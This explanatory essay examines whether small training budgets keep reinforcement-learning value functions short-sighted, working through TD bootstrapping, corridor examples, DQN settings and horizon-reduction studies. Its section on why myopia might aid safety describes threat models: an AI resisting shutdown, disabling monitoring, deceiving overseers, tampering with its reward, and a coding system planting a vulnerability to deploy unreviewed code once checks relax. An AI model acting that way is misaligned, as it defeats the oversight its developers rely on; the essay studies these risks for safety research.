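# Whether limited training compute reliably keeps learned value functions short-sighted

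## Value functions, bootstrapping and three kinds of short-sightedness

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many methods rely on a value function, a learned estimate of long-run reward, which is often trained by bootstrapping, or correcting each prediction using the next one. Information about a distant reward then reaches earlier predictions slowly. One hope for safety is that an agent trained with little enough compute might therefore never learn to give weight to distant outcomes, and so might never plan for them. Whether this hope is sound depends on what is short-sighted about the agent, because "myopia" covers several different things.

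### States, rewards and returns

The program that learns is the *agent*, and whatever it interacts with is the *environment*. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. In chess the state is the position on the board, and the reward might be 1 for a winning move and 0 for every other move. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on the state. Many tasks are divided into *episodes*, which end when the environment reaches a terminal state, such as checkmate in chess.

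Reinforcement learning aims at a policy with a high *return*, the sum of rewards from the present step onward:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how far off it is. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in a task that never ends, and it favours rewards that come soon (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route is worth slightly more. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

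The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the *discount horizon* and is roughly the number of future steps that count. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still have some influence. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.37, and the weight doesn't drop below 0.01 until about step 460. The horizon's length in seconds depends on the task. If a robot acts ten times a second, as in one of Murphy's examples, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds.

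### How an agent learns a value function

A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a state, or from an action taken in a state. An estimate for actions is called a *Q-function*. In many agents, a component called the *critic* computes the value function, and a separate component chooses actions.

Murphy illustrates the idea with a corridor of three states, s1, s2 and s3, with a terminal state at each end. The only reward is 1, for stepping from s3 into the terminal state next to it, the goal. With γ = 0.9, the correct values under the best policy are 1 for s3, 0.9 for s2 and 0.81 for s1. With γ = 0, the step from s3 to the goal has a value of 1 and every other action has a value of 0, even moving towards the goal from s1 or s2.

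An agent starts without these numbers and has to estimate them from experience. The most direct way is to play on to the end of the episode, add up the rewards that actually came, and move the estimate part of the way towards the total. That total is the *Monte Carlo return*. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD, does not wait for the end. After one step from state s to state s′, with reward r, the one-step version makes this change:

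V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The expression r + γV(s′) is the *target*, and the whole bracket is the *TD error*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the TD error as the gap between the old estimate and one improved by a single step.

Suppose that partway through training in the corridor the agent has V(s2) = 0.2 and V(s3) = 0.6, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. It moves from s2 to s3 and gets no reward. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, the error is 0.54 − 0.2 = 0.34, and V(s2) rises by half of that, to 0.37. The agent has raised its estimate for s2 without reaching the goal this time, and the information came entirely from V(s3). If V(s3) had still been zero, the target would have been zero too, and the agent would have learned nothing about the goal from this step.

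*Bootstrapping* means updating one estimate towards a target that contains another. Its practical advantage, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, is that the agent can compute the target at every step, whereas a Monte Carlo target needs a complete episode. Q-functions can also be bootstrapped. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, replaces V(s′) in the target with the highest Q-value available in s′.

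Between the two methods lies the *n-step return*, which sums n observed rewards before it bootstraps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it as

G_t^(n) = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n−1} + γ^n V(s_{t+n})

With n = 1, the n-step return is the one-step TD target. If n runs to the end of the episode, the formula no longer includes a value estimate and becomes the Monte Carlo return.

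A Monte Carlo return is correct on average but noisy, because it sums every random reward along the way. A one-step target is much less noisy, because it contains only one random reward and one random transition, but it inherits any error in V(s′). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that Richard Sutton, who proposed TD learning in 1988, tried both on a random walk with five states, where one-step TD converged faster and from less data. The survey also notes that the bias from V(s′) shrinks as V improves. Short-sightedness from too little training is a case of this bias. Estimates near the start of a task are too low because the estimates used as their targets do not yet reflect the reward. The *reach* of a value function is the number of steps back from a reward at which the learned values already reflect it. In the corridor, an agent that has just found the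 goal for the first time has a reach of one. The compute argument depends on how fast reach grows with training.

### Three things that go by the name of myopia

A *myopic objective* is defined in the training code and gives no credit for reward beyond a set number of steps. *Short-sighted values* are learned value estimates that omit distant rewards, regardless of the objective. *Short-sighted behaviour* means choices that do not respond to distant consequences, whatever the cause. Testing for it requires changing those consequences and checking whether the agent's actions change too.

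People slide easily from one of these to another, and the compute argument needs them to go together. They often come apart.

An agent can learn short-sighted values even when its objective is far-sighted. Suppose the corridor is lengthened so that the goal is fifty steps from the start, γ is 0.99, all the estimates start at zero, and one-step TD is stopped soon after the agent first reaches the reward. At the starting state, the objective gives that reward a weight of about 0.6, but the learned value is still zero. The safety hope depends on agents being undertrained in this way.

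Short-sighted values do not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, though. A chess program might have a value function that registers only what will happen in the next move or two. If the program searches ten moves ahead before it plays, and uses the value function to score the position at the end of each line, a trap eleven moves away still affects its choice. Searching over future action sequences at the time of acting is called *lookahead*.

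Short-sighted behaviour also doesn't show that the values are short-sighted. The critic may have accurate estimates along the whole corridor while the actor, the part that chooses actions, hasn't yet learned from them and still moves at random. If the goal moves to the other end and only the critic relearns, the actions stay the same. Someone who watched only the actions would conclude that the agent had learned nothing about the goal, even though the critic had. A little more training of the actor could then change the behaviour quickly.

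A myopic objective doesn't guarantee short-sighted values either. Suppose a grandmaster grades a chess learner after every move, and the learner's objective counts only the grade for that move. Because the grandmaster grades with the rest of the game in mind, the learned values can still depend on a result forty moves away, and the learner chooses its moves according to those values.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay on AI alignment, has a stranger example, in which an agent with purely short-term motives acts as if it cared about later episodes. The agent can press a button that gives it +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. If it cares only about the present episode, it ought to press. But if it thinks its predecessors reason just as it does, then when it refrains it can be fairly confident that the agent before it refrained too. It gives up 1 but avoids the −10, for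 a net gain of 9. The agent also has a reason to refrain if the penalty instead falls on every agent after time step 1,000 and it does not know which step it is at. Pressing then loses more than it gains once the agent puts the chance of being past step 1,000 above 10%.

These thought experiments involve agents that reason in sophisticated ways about copies of themselves, which a small value learner halfway through training does not do. A commenter on the essay also argues that current training methods, given suitable training environments, push reward-seeking agents away from such bargains. The essay's more general point, that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal (such as "do not press the button"), is harder to dismiss. It means that knowing an agent is myopic is never enough to determine what it will do.

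### Why short-sightedness might make an agent safer

Many of the worst things an AI system could do require effort or lost reward now in exchange for reward later. Gathering money or computer access takes effort that brings no immediate reward. Behaving well under supervision in order to misbehave once it ends means giving up whatever reward the misbehaviour would have brought now. An agent that gives no weight to distant reward has no reason to do either.

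*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, gives an early argument that agents maximizing only the reward of the present time step have no incentive to carry out long-term plans or to accept a loss now for a gain later. These agents might therefore be less prone to failures such as resisting the off-switch, disabling monitoring and creating further agents to help, since these might take several steps to pay off. *Open Problems with Myopia* applies the same reasoning to deception, which one can view as giving up reward now for reward later. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead, and notes that this agent will never start to build new capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps.

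In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give the most developed recent version. They distinguish misaligned systems with short-horizon goals, which they consider easier to identify and address, from those with long-horizon goals, which could lead to severe harm. They worry most about a system that pursues a long-horizon goal its developers did not intend, is aware of the difference, and deliberately disempowers people to reach it. In one of their scenarios, a coding system is rewarded for every software change that goes live, so it learns to aim for deployment rather than the good code its developers wanted. Once the developers trust it and relax their checks, it inserts a vulnerability that will later let it deploy code without review. The system has reason to do this only if it values those later deployments. Shah and colleagues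 therefore include a limited planning horizon among their safer design patterns. Under this pattern, training makes no updates based on outcomes beyond a fixed time, so it does not reinforce elaborate plans for exploiting the reward.

A short-sighted agent can still do harm, because many harmful actions are rewarded immediately. Shah and colleagues' short-horizon examples include an assistant that tells users what they want to hear, and *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that a myopic agent still has an incentive to tamper with whatever produces its reward. Short-sightedness also reduces performance, because many useful tasks need long plans.

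Leike and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both limit the agent's planning horizon through its objective. If an agent is short-sighted only because its training ended too early, its objective still rewards long plans, but its value estimates don't yet reflect this. The compute argument applies the safety motivation for myopic objectives to short-sighted value estimates, and this step needs its own defence.

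### What "reliable" has to mean

Agents early in training may often neglect distant rewards, and a developer may find this useful as a rough forecast. To count as a safety property, though, this short-sightedness must meet three stricter requirements.

If limited compute is to keep value functions short-sighted reliably, the effect must hold across algorithms and tasks. Developers often change their learning methods, mostly for speed, so a limit that appears only with one-step TD on a long corridor is weak evidence about the next system. A compute budget that keeps values short-sighted in one task must also do so in others, or developers must at least be able to tell beforehand which tasks are exceptions.

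The limit on an agent's foresight must survive deployment and further training. A deployed agent may use lookahead that it did not have in training or face new situations, and its owners may later resume training for reasons unrelated to safety. If any of these changes can lengthen the agent's foresight without anyone intending it, the limit is only temporary.

Someone must also be able to check the limit. With a myopic objective, the number of steps is written in the training code, although the agent's behaviour may not respect it. A limit that comes from compute has no such number, so an inspector would have to measure how far ahead the learned values extend, and then test separately whether the agent's choices respond to anything beyond that. The button in *Open Problems with Myopia* shows what a behavioural test might look like. It carries a consequence over from one episode to the next,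 which ordinary training environments do not do, so it can expose a sensitivity to later reward that would otherwise stay hidden.

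## How slow bootstrapping could keep an undertrained agent short-sighted

The hope that a small training budget keeps an agent short-sighted rests on four premises about an agent that learns by one-step TD:

1. The agent's value estimates start near zero.
2. Each pass of training carries information about a reward back by one step.
3. Training stops before information about distant rewards has reached the states where the agent makes its important choices.
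4. The agent chooses whichever action has the highest learned value.

If all four hold, the agent's choices ignore distant rewards, even when its objective counts them.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, since it does not seem to have a standard published statement. Its parts depend on different things. The programmer chooses the initial value estimates, the algorithm determines how fast information about later rewards spreads to earlier states, and the budget and task length determine whether training stops before that information arrives. The agent's design determines whether it acts on its value estimates alone.

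### An exact case: planning with a known model

The argument holds exactly when the agent already has a full description of its environment, meaning the reward for every action in every state and the probability of each next state. It can then compute Q-values without any experience, by a method called *value iteration*. It starts with a table Q_0 full of zeros and recomputes every entry from the previous table:

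Q_k(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q_{k−1}(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, and a *sweep* is one recomputation of the whole table. After one sweep, the table holds only immediate rewards. After two, each entry also includes the discounted best reward available one step later. Each further sweep adds one more step. Q_k(s, a) is therefore the highest expected discounted reward that the agent can collect in k steps if it begins with action a, and rewards after step k don't affect it.

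An agent that stops after k sweeps and picks the action with the highest Q_k is therefore a k-step planner. Suppose it stands in a corridor with γ = 0.99, where the fiftieth step forward brings a reward of 1, and a door beside it gives a reward of 0.2 and ends the episode. After 49 sweeps, the agent values walking on at zero and takes the door. After the fiftieth, it values walking on at 0.99^49, or about 0.61, so it walks on, and further sweeps don't change that. This is the best case for the argument that limited compute keeps an agent short-sighted, because the number of sweeps exactly determines how far ahead the agent looks.

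The match with k-step planning is exact only if the value estimates start at zero. With other starting values, k sweeps give the value of the best k-step plan for an agent that also receives, after the last step, the starting estimate for the state it has reached, discounted by γ^k. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018), a paper on learning from delayed rewards, gives the same algebra for a fixed policy without discounting. In that case, the starting values remain as an extra term that vanishes only if they are zero. Discounting shrinks this term slowly, and at γ = 0.99 it still has about 90% of its weight after ten sweeps.

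How much this matters depends on the starting values. If every state starts at the same value and the task never ends, every action gets the same bonus and the agent still chooses like a k-step planner. In a task that can end, only actions that keep the episode going get the bonus. If every nonterminal state in the corridor starts at 1 and the terminal states start at 0, then after ten sweeps the agent rates walking on at 0.90 and walks past the door. This looks patient, but the agent would do the same in a corridor with no reward at the end. Starting values left over from earlier training weaken the argument more, because they may already contain accurate information about rewards hundreds of steps away, in which case training for only ten sweeps doesn't limit the agent to looking ten steps ahead.

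### Learning from experience in a long corridor

Because a learning agent has no model of its environment, it has to walk the corridor. At each visit it moves its estimate only a fraction α of the way to the target, so useful information travels more slowly than one step per pass.

Take a corridor in which each state leads to the next and the only reward is 1, on the last step. Write V_n(d) for the estimate, after n passes, of the state d steps from the reward. All estimates start at zero. On each pass the agent walks from the far end to the reward and updates each state as it leaves, so every state learns from its neighbour's estimate as the previous pass left it:

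V_n(d) = (1 − α) V_{n−1}(d) + α γ V_{n−1}(d − 1)

For the last state, d = 1, the target is simply the reward of 1. The solution is

V_n(d) = γ^(d−1) · P(Binomial(n, α) ≥ d)

Binomial(n, α) is the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The factor γ^(d−1) is the correct value of the state, and the probability is the fraction of that value the agent has learned so far. This fraction follows the same rule as the coin tosses. To get at least d heads in n tosses, either the last toss is tails and the earlier tosses gave at least d heads, or the last toss is heads and the earlier tosses gave at least d − 1. The chances of tails and heads, 1 − α and α, are the weights in the update.

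With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the state 50 steps from the reward has a correct value of about 0.61. The agent learns it on this schedule:

| Passes | Fraction learned | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 200 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 300 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 600 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The value is exactly zero for the first 49 passes. It becomes positive on pass 50, when fifty tosses can all land heads, but it is tiny. The farthest state with a nonzero value does move back one step per pass, as the second premise says. But the distance over which values are large enough to matter grows by only about α steps per pass, because n tosses give about αn heads. Here that is about one step every ten passes.

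The boundary between learned and unlearned states is also fairly sharp. At pass 500, the state 37 steps from the reward has 98% of its correct value, while the state 63 steps away has about 3%. An agent whose training stopped there would have accurate values for states near the reward and values close to zero for distant ones, as the compute argument predicts.

How much protection this gives depends on how much compute each update takes. Five hundred passes over fifty states come to 25,000 updates of a few arithmetic operations each, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. A reward twice as far away needs about twice as many passes and four times as many updates. A compute budget therefore limits learning only if the delay is very long, each update takes a lot of compute, or α is small. Noisy tasks favor a smaller α, since a large one makes the estimates jump with every random reward,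 and at α = 0.01 the wait for the 50-step state grows to about 5,000 passes. Other methods can shorten the wait: n-step targets shorten the chain of updates, and a neural network can spread a value to states that the chain has not reached.

### When the agent's choice changes

Suppose the door is back at the state 50 steps from the final reward, where taking it gives a reward of 0.2 and ends the episode, and the agent has already learned the door's value. Under the agent's objective, walking on is worth three times as much as taking the door. The agent still takes the door until its learned value for walking on passes 0.2, around pass 470.

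The agent's behaviour gives little warning of the switch, though an inspector who could read the value table would see it coming. The learned value of walking on rises from about 0.14 at pass 450 to about 0.28 forty passes later. Someone who tested only the agent's choices at pass 450 would see it take the door every time and might conclude that it was safely short-sighted.

The size of the competing reward also affects when the agent switches. If the door's reward is only 0.01, the switch comes near pass 370. If the reward is zero, a greedy agent walks on as soon as it assigns any positive value to doing so. In exact arithmetic, that happens at pass 50, when its estimate is about 6 × 10⁻⁵¹ and the correct value is 0.61. A neural network's ordinary errors would be far larger than that difference, so a real agent would switch later, but it could still switch long before its values were accurate.

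This helps safety in some cases but not others. Plans that require effort now resemble the corridor with a door that gives a reward, where short-sightedness lasts longest. But when two actions give the same reward now and differ only in what they make possible later, even a small effect of the later reward on the learned values is enough to decide between them.

These counts are all for passes along the long path, which an agent that prefers the door seldom takes. If the agent explores by choosing at random at the door in one episode out of ten, it walks on in 5% of episodes, so 470 passes take about 9,400 episodes. If it must also choose correctly between two actions at each of the fifty steps, and chooses at random, it reaches the reward in fewer than one episode in 10¹⁵. In practice it never reaches the reward, so it has no value to propagate back along the path.

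That agent is short-sighted because of poor exploration, not slow bootstrapping. Monte Carlo returns would not help, since they too need an episode that reaches the reward. One human demonstration could fix this by showing the agent the reward, but an agent held back by slow bootstrapping would still need hundreds of passes.

### Whether the delay grows exponentially

If the number of updates needed grows only in proportion to the delay, the barrier is weak, because a developer with ten times the compute can handle delays ten times as long. Arjona-Medina and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that the number of updates TD needs to correct its estimates for a delayed reward grows exponentially with the delay. If that were true in general, a delay of a few hundred steps would require more compute than any developer could conceivably have.

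The theorem assumes that all Q-values start at zero and that the only reward comes at the end of the episode. Under these assumptions, the state i steps before the last one gets its first update no earlier than episode i, and the size of that update is α^(i+1) times the reward. The corridor example is consistent with this, since the chance of d heads in d tosses, with probability α of heads on each, is α^d. For α = 0.1 and d = 50, that is 10⁻⁵⁰.

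But the first update is by far the smallest, because the number of ways to get fifty heads rises steeply with the number of tosses. By pass 500, the agent has learned half the value. A tiny first correction therefore doesn't imply exponentially many passes, and in the corridor the number of passes grows only linearly with its length. Arjona-Medina and colleagues allow for this case. Citing earlier work, they describe TD as "superquadratic", which is far milder than exponential, when the learning rate is fixed and the agent always travels the same sequence of states. The corridor roughly matches this description if one counts single updates instead of passes, since d/α passes over d states make d²/α updates.

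Their exponential claim is about agents whose paths are random, because the environment is random or because the agents explore. A pass then helps a given state only if the agent visits it and moves on to a state that already has some information about the reward. Both may be rare in a task with many branches, so learning there could plausibly be extremely slow. But the theorem bounds the size of the first update, not the total number of updates the agent needs.

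The theorem also covers *eligibility traces*, which pass part of each TD error directly to states visited earlier in the episode. This share also decays exponentially, as (γλ)^k for a state k steps back, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a state fifty steps back still gets a 0.3% share on the first pass. We can therefore infer little about how long an agent will stay short-sighted from the fact that the decay is exponential.

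A learning rate of 1/n at the nth update, a common assumption in the theory, does make learning exponentially slow even on a fixed path. Each estimate is then the average of all its past targets, including the many early zeros. In coin terms, the nth toss lands heads with probability 1/n, so the expected number of heads grows only logarithmically with n. Reaching fifty expected heads takes more than 10²¹ passes, compared with about 2,000 for a rate of 1/n^0.6, which falls more slowly.

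Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, prove this contrast in general. Q-learning's convergence time can grow exponentially with the discount horizon when the learning rate at time t is 1/t, but it grows only polynomially when the rate is 1/t^ω, for ω between ½ and 1. They also give a simple example in which the exponential growth is unavoidable with the 1/t rate.

Uneven exploration can add to the problem. *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (Szepesvári, 1997) showed that the error eventually shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^(R(1−γ)) when that exponent is below ½. R is the frequency of the agent's rarest state-action pair divided by that of its most common one. Even if the agent visits every pair equally often (R = 1), γ = 0.99 gives an exponent of 0.01, so t must grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ to halve the bound. If the rarest pair comes up a hundredth as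 often as the most common one, the exponent falls to 0.0001. These are worst-case guarantees, and a particular agent may learn far faster.

The 1/n result's support for the compute argument is weakened because a developer can remove the slowness by changing one setting, the learning rate schedule. Developers of deep reinforcement learning systems usually keep the learning rate constant or lower it gently anyway, because training then goes better.

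### Short horizons can converge first

The corridor has a single reward at its end, and most tasks pay out more often. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, offer evidence that short-range values can come first in those tasks too. Their method, TD(Δ), splits one far-sighted value function into a sum. The first component is a value function with a very short discount horizon, and each later component is the difference that a longer horizon makes:

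W_0 = V_γ0, and W_z = V_γz − V_γ(z−1)

A test on a ring of five states used discount factors from 0 to 0.9375, with each discount horizon double the one before, from 1 to 16. Each component of the value function starts at zero and has its own TD update, which uses the value function for the next shorter horizon as the reward. Romoff and colleagues note that components with shorter horizons can converge faster and that the longer ones can then bootstrap from them.

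An error bound from Kearns and Singh helps explain how slow bootstrapping could keep an undertrained agent short-sighted. In a simplified version of one-step TD that updates all states in each phase, the error inherited from the previous phase is multiplied by γ each time, leaving aside sampling noise. At γ = 0.9 it halves in about 7 phases, and at γ = 0.99 in about 69. Halfway through training, an agent could easily have sound estimates of rewards over the next ten steps but poor estimates over the next hundred.

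This supports the compute argument's claim that agents learn short-horizon values before long-horizon ones, but it doesn't establish a limit on how far ahead an undertrained agent can look. Romoff and colleagues were trying to speed up the learning of long-horizon values, and they measured value errors on the ring and scores in Atari games. They did not test whether half-trained agents ignore distant rewards. They also prove that if the value function is linear, every component has the same learning rate and the other settings are suitably matched, the components add up at every step to exactly what ordinary TD would have learned. The gain over ordinary TD comes from treating the components differently, for instance by letting the short-horizon ones learn faster.

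Long chains of bootstrapping can also make long-range values unreliable, which is easy to mistake for short-sightedness. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, a blog post responding to Seohong Park's essay "Q-learning is not yet scalable", describes how the bias in each bootstrapped target compounds along the chain in long tasks. If every target is too high by 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the errors can add up to 1, as much as the whole reward in the corridor. An agent with such errors might ignore a distant reward or pursue one that does not exist.

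### The nearest published view

Blake Richards, a researcher at McGill University and the AI institute Mila in Montreal, comes closest to making this argument in print, but he doesn't actually make it. In an interview excerpted in *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he describes the problem of *credit assignment*, or working out which past action deserves credit for a later result. He asks how a learner can connect an action to an outcome felt a month later. "Current AI systems can't do that," he says, referring to GPT-3-era systems.

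The interviewer explains in the comments that credit assignment came up mostly in connection with research at Richards's lab, and that Richards did not offer it as evidence that powerful AI is hard to build. His stated reasons for not worrying about AI concern generality. He expects an AI that is good at writing code not to be particularly good at manipulating people or escaping their control. He also does not say that a small compute budget would keep an agent safe.

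Richards's best-known example is about exploration. Standard algorithms struggled with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, because an agent that acts at random dies constantly. He describes a solution, developed at Uber, in which the agent returns to a point it has already reached safely and explores from there. By his account, this solved the problem of reaching the reward, which the corridor with fifty choices also illustrates. One commenter cites the success as proof that researchers had solved long-term credit assignment, which is a separate problem.

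Another reply in the same thread matters more for the compute argument. Its writer agrees that reinforcement learning algorithms of the time mostly could not do long-term credit assignment when trained from scratch, but doubts that powerful AI needs it. People or other AI systems can tell the learner which of its actions were useful, which replaces one distant reward with many near ones. Developers can also supervise a system's reasoning instead of waiting for its results, or train a model to predict data on some hard task and let general intelligence develop because good predictions require it. The writer also points out that human long-term planning does not work by trial and error. An AI system that learned to plan in one of these ways could plan for distant outcomes even if its value function looked only a few steps ahead.

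## How the learning algorithm changes the limit

The agent in the corridor kept its values in a table and learned by one-step TD. Most current agents use a neural network instead of a table, and many bootstrap less often than every step. Both changes affect how far back information about a reward can travel on a given training budget.

### Whether slow bootstrapping limited DQN

DQN (deep Q-network) is the program DeepMind used in 2015 to learn Atari games from screen images. It learns Q-values by one-step TD, but its targets come from a *target network*, a frozen copy of the learning network that is refreshed at intervals. Between refreshes, the targets stay the same, so training can carry information about a reward only one step further back than the copy already has it. If we ignore generalization across states, each refresh adds at most one step to the reach, so the number of refreshes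 in a training run limits the reach.

*Dopamine* (2018), which describes a research framework that reimplements DQN, lists the settings of the 2015 DQN paper. The discount factor is 0.99, the network updates once every four agent steps, the target network refreshes every 10,000 steps, and training lasts 50 million steps.

The number of refreshes depends on the units of these figures. DQN acts only on every fourth frame, so 50 million frames would be 12.5 million agent steps. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), agents act on every fifth frame, and 50 million frames come to only 2.5 million network updates. The unit of the 10,000 is also ambiguous. *Dopamine* counts it in agent steps, while *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) counts the same number in network updates for Double DQN, a close variant of DQN.

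| What the figures count | Network updates | Refreshes | Weight of a reward that many steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million game frames, refresh every 10,000 updates | 3.1 million | about 310 | 0.04 |
| 50 million agent steps, refresh every 10,000 updates | 12.5 million | 1,250 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50 million agent steps, refresh every 10,000 agent steps | 12.5 million | 5,000 | 10⁻²² |

The discount horizon is 100 steps, and the limit from compute is well above that on every count. By the end of training, the discount factor in the objective was therefore probably the tighter limit on DQN's foresight. A developer would have had to stop training about a third of the way through on the lowest count, or after the first 2% on the highest, to keep the number of refreshes below 100.

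The reach could be well below the ceiling. Each update uses 32 transitions from a store of a million, so even 10,000 updates sample each stored transition only 0.32 times on average. A lookup table that learned from such samples would reach about 85 steps on the lowest count and between 340 and 390 on the other two, if each state appeared once in the store and every update moved the estimate all the way to its target. The compute limit is below the discount horizon only on the lowest count, and only slightly.

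Later work has extended both limits. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) describes a fast Atari agent for desktop computers. The agent refreshes its target network every 500 updates, five to twenty times as often as DQN, depending on how one counts. It also raises γ to 0.997, for a discount horizon of about 333 steps, because at 0.99 even an agent that maximizes its discounted return can miss the highest total score.

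### One-step and 64-step targets on the same task

Atari games mix many difficulties. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the target with a simple task called combination-lock. The lock is a row of states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward by one state and the other sends it back to the start, so the agent has to know the correct action in every state to reach the goal. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it gets there, with no discounting. The locks had between 256 and 4,096 states.

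One experiment compared ordinary one-step DQN with a version that sums 64 rewards before it bootstraps. Both learned from fixed datasets that covered the states and actions evenly, so poor exploration can't explain a failure. The states had binary labels in a random order, so a state's label gave the network little information about its distance from the goal. Both versions had the same correct Q-values to learn and the same budget of 5 million updates.

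As the locks got longer, one-step DQN's success rate fell faster than the 64-step version's. The two versions had similar TD errors, but one-step DQN had much larger *Q errors*, the gaps between the learned values and the true ones, and these grew with distance from the goal. A larger network, a lower learning rate or a slower target network helped one-step DQN little or not at all, whereas the 64-step version did far better with a network of the default size. Park and colleagues concede that one-step DQN might still succeed with a very low learning rate and a much larger network, but they claim that the resources it needs rise steeply with the length of the task.

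The TD errors can be small even when the values are very wrong, because small errors add up over many steps. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed chain without discounting, the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors between that state and the goal. Suppose each one-step error has a typical size of 0.05 and the chain has 4,096 steps. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their total grows with the square root of the number of steps and is typically about 3.2. If they all have the same sign, the total is about 205. The training loss is the same in both cases, so a developer can't distinguish them by the loss alone.

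Discounting stops the sum of errors from growing without limit. At γ = 0.99, independent errors add up to at most about seven times the size of one error, however long the task is. Errors that build up over thousands of steps are therefore mainly a problem for agents with very far-sighted objectives.

### Missing values and corrupted values

The compute argument concerns cases where information about distant outcomes has not yet reached the value estimates, as with the undertrained corridor agent that takes the door every time. In a lock, after 100 sweeps of value iteration, every action more than 100 steps from the goal would have a value of −100, so the agent would have no preference between the two actions there. Both agents are short-sighted, and their behaviour is predictable.

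Accumulated error instead leaves an agent that still has preferences about distant outcomes, but some of them are mistaken. At the first state of a 4,096-step lock, the correct action is worth −4,096 and the wrong one −4,097. If the two estimates are off by different amounts, even an error of 3 can reverse their order, and the agent then keeps returning to the start.

Incomplete propagation of value information and accumulated error probably both affected the lock results. In a lock, a state that the information has not reached has a TD error of about 1 in magnitude, because every step gives a reward of -1. One-step DQN had TD errors similar to those of the much more accurate 64-step version, so accumulated error seems to explain Park and colleagues' result better, although the comparison doesn't settle it.

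Missing information may matter more in the version of the lock that Xu and colleagues ran. The error of one-step TD grew about a thousandfold as the lock grew from 512 to 4,096 states. The lock became only eight times as long, so the error at each step must have grown too. Training lasted a million updates. In the paper's shared settings, the target network moves 0.5% of the way towards the learning network at each update, which creates a lag of about 200 updates per step of the chain. If the lock runs used that setting, information would have taken about 820,000 updates to cross 4,096 states, even with perfect learning at each one. Training on the longest lock may therefore have been too short, as the compute argument predicts.

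*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) provides clear evidence of corruption from training a simulated humanoid robot to cross a giant maze. The reward is always −1 or 0, so no correct value can be above zero. In 14 of 15 runs with one-step TD, the average Q-value rose past zero and reached magnitudes above 900. These agents predicted large positive rewards that the task could not give, rather than just leaving out the later penalties as a short-sighted agent would.

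An agent with values like these is unlikely to carry out a long plan successfully, which is some protection. But it doesn't reliably ignore distant outcomes, as it would if the compute argument were right. In the corridor, it might take the door after one training run and walk past it after the next. A low score on a long task doesn't show whether an agent ignores distant outcomes or misjudges them, so a developer who wants to know must compare its values with true returns.

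### More data, larger networks and longer training

Park and colleagues also tested whether enough resources would solve the problem in harder tasks. They used four simulated robotics tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data. In one task, a robot arm moves eight cubes into place. In two others, it presses buttons to solve the puzzle "Lights Out", in which each press also changes the neighbouring lights. In the last, a humanoid crosses the giant maze. The datasets ranged from one million to one billion transitions, up to a thousand times the usual size.

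Park and colleagues tried four standard methods on four tasks, and none of the methods solved all four, even with a billion transitions. All of them failed completely on the task with eight cubes, and performance often levelled off far below 100%. Park and colleagues then enlarged the network of SAC+BC, which learns its values by one-step TD, by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters. This improved performance on some tasks, but the method still did not master them. Training five times as long, for 25 million updates, helped in the maze and made no significant difference elsewhere. The data were not obviously the cause, since the same methods generally did well on versions of the tasks with fewer cubes or buttons, using data collected in the same way.

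Changing the target helped much more. Switching SAC+BC to n-step returns, while keeping the network and the rest of the objective the same, improved it substantially on many of the tasks, raising its final performance as well as its learning speed.

The other successful change was hierarchy. A high-level policy picks an intermediate goal some steps ahead, and a low-level policy chooses the actions to reach it. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, combines this hierarchy with a value function that bootstraps only once per intermediate goal. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods that achieved more than trivial performance on all four tasks, though neither mastered all four.

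A network 35 times larger and five times the training barely improved the agents on long tasks, so the one-step target was limiting them, rather than compute. A developer with a small budget might expect their own agent to stay poor at long tasks too, but anyone can easily replace that target. Developers have an ordinary reason to do so, because their agents then work better, and a cap on training compute would not have prevented it.

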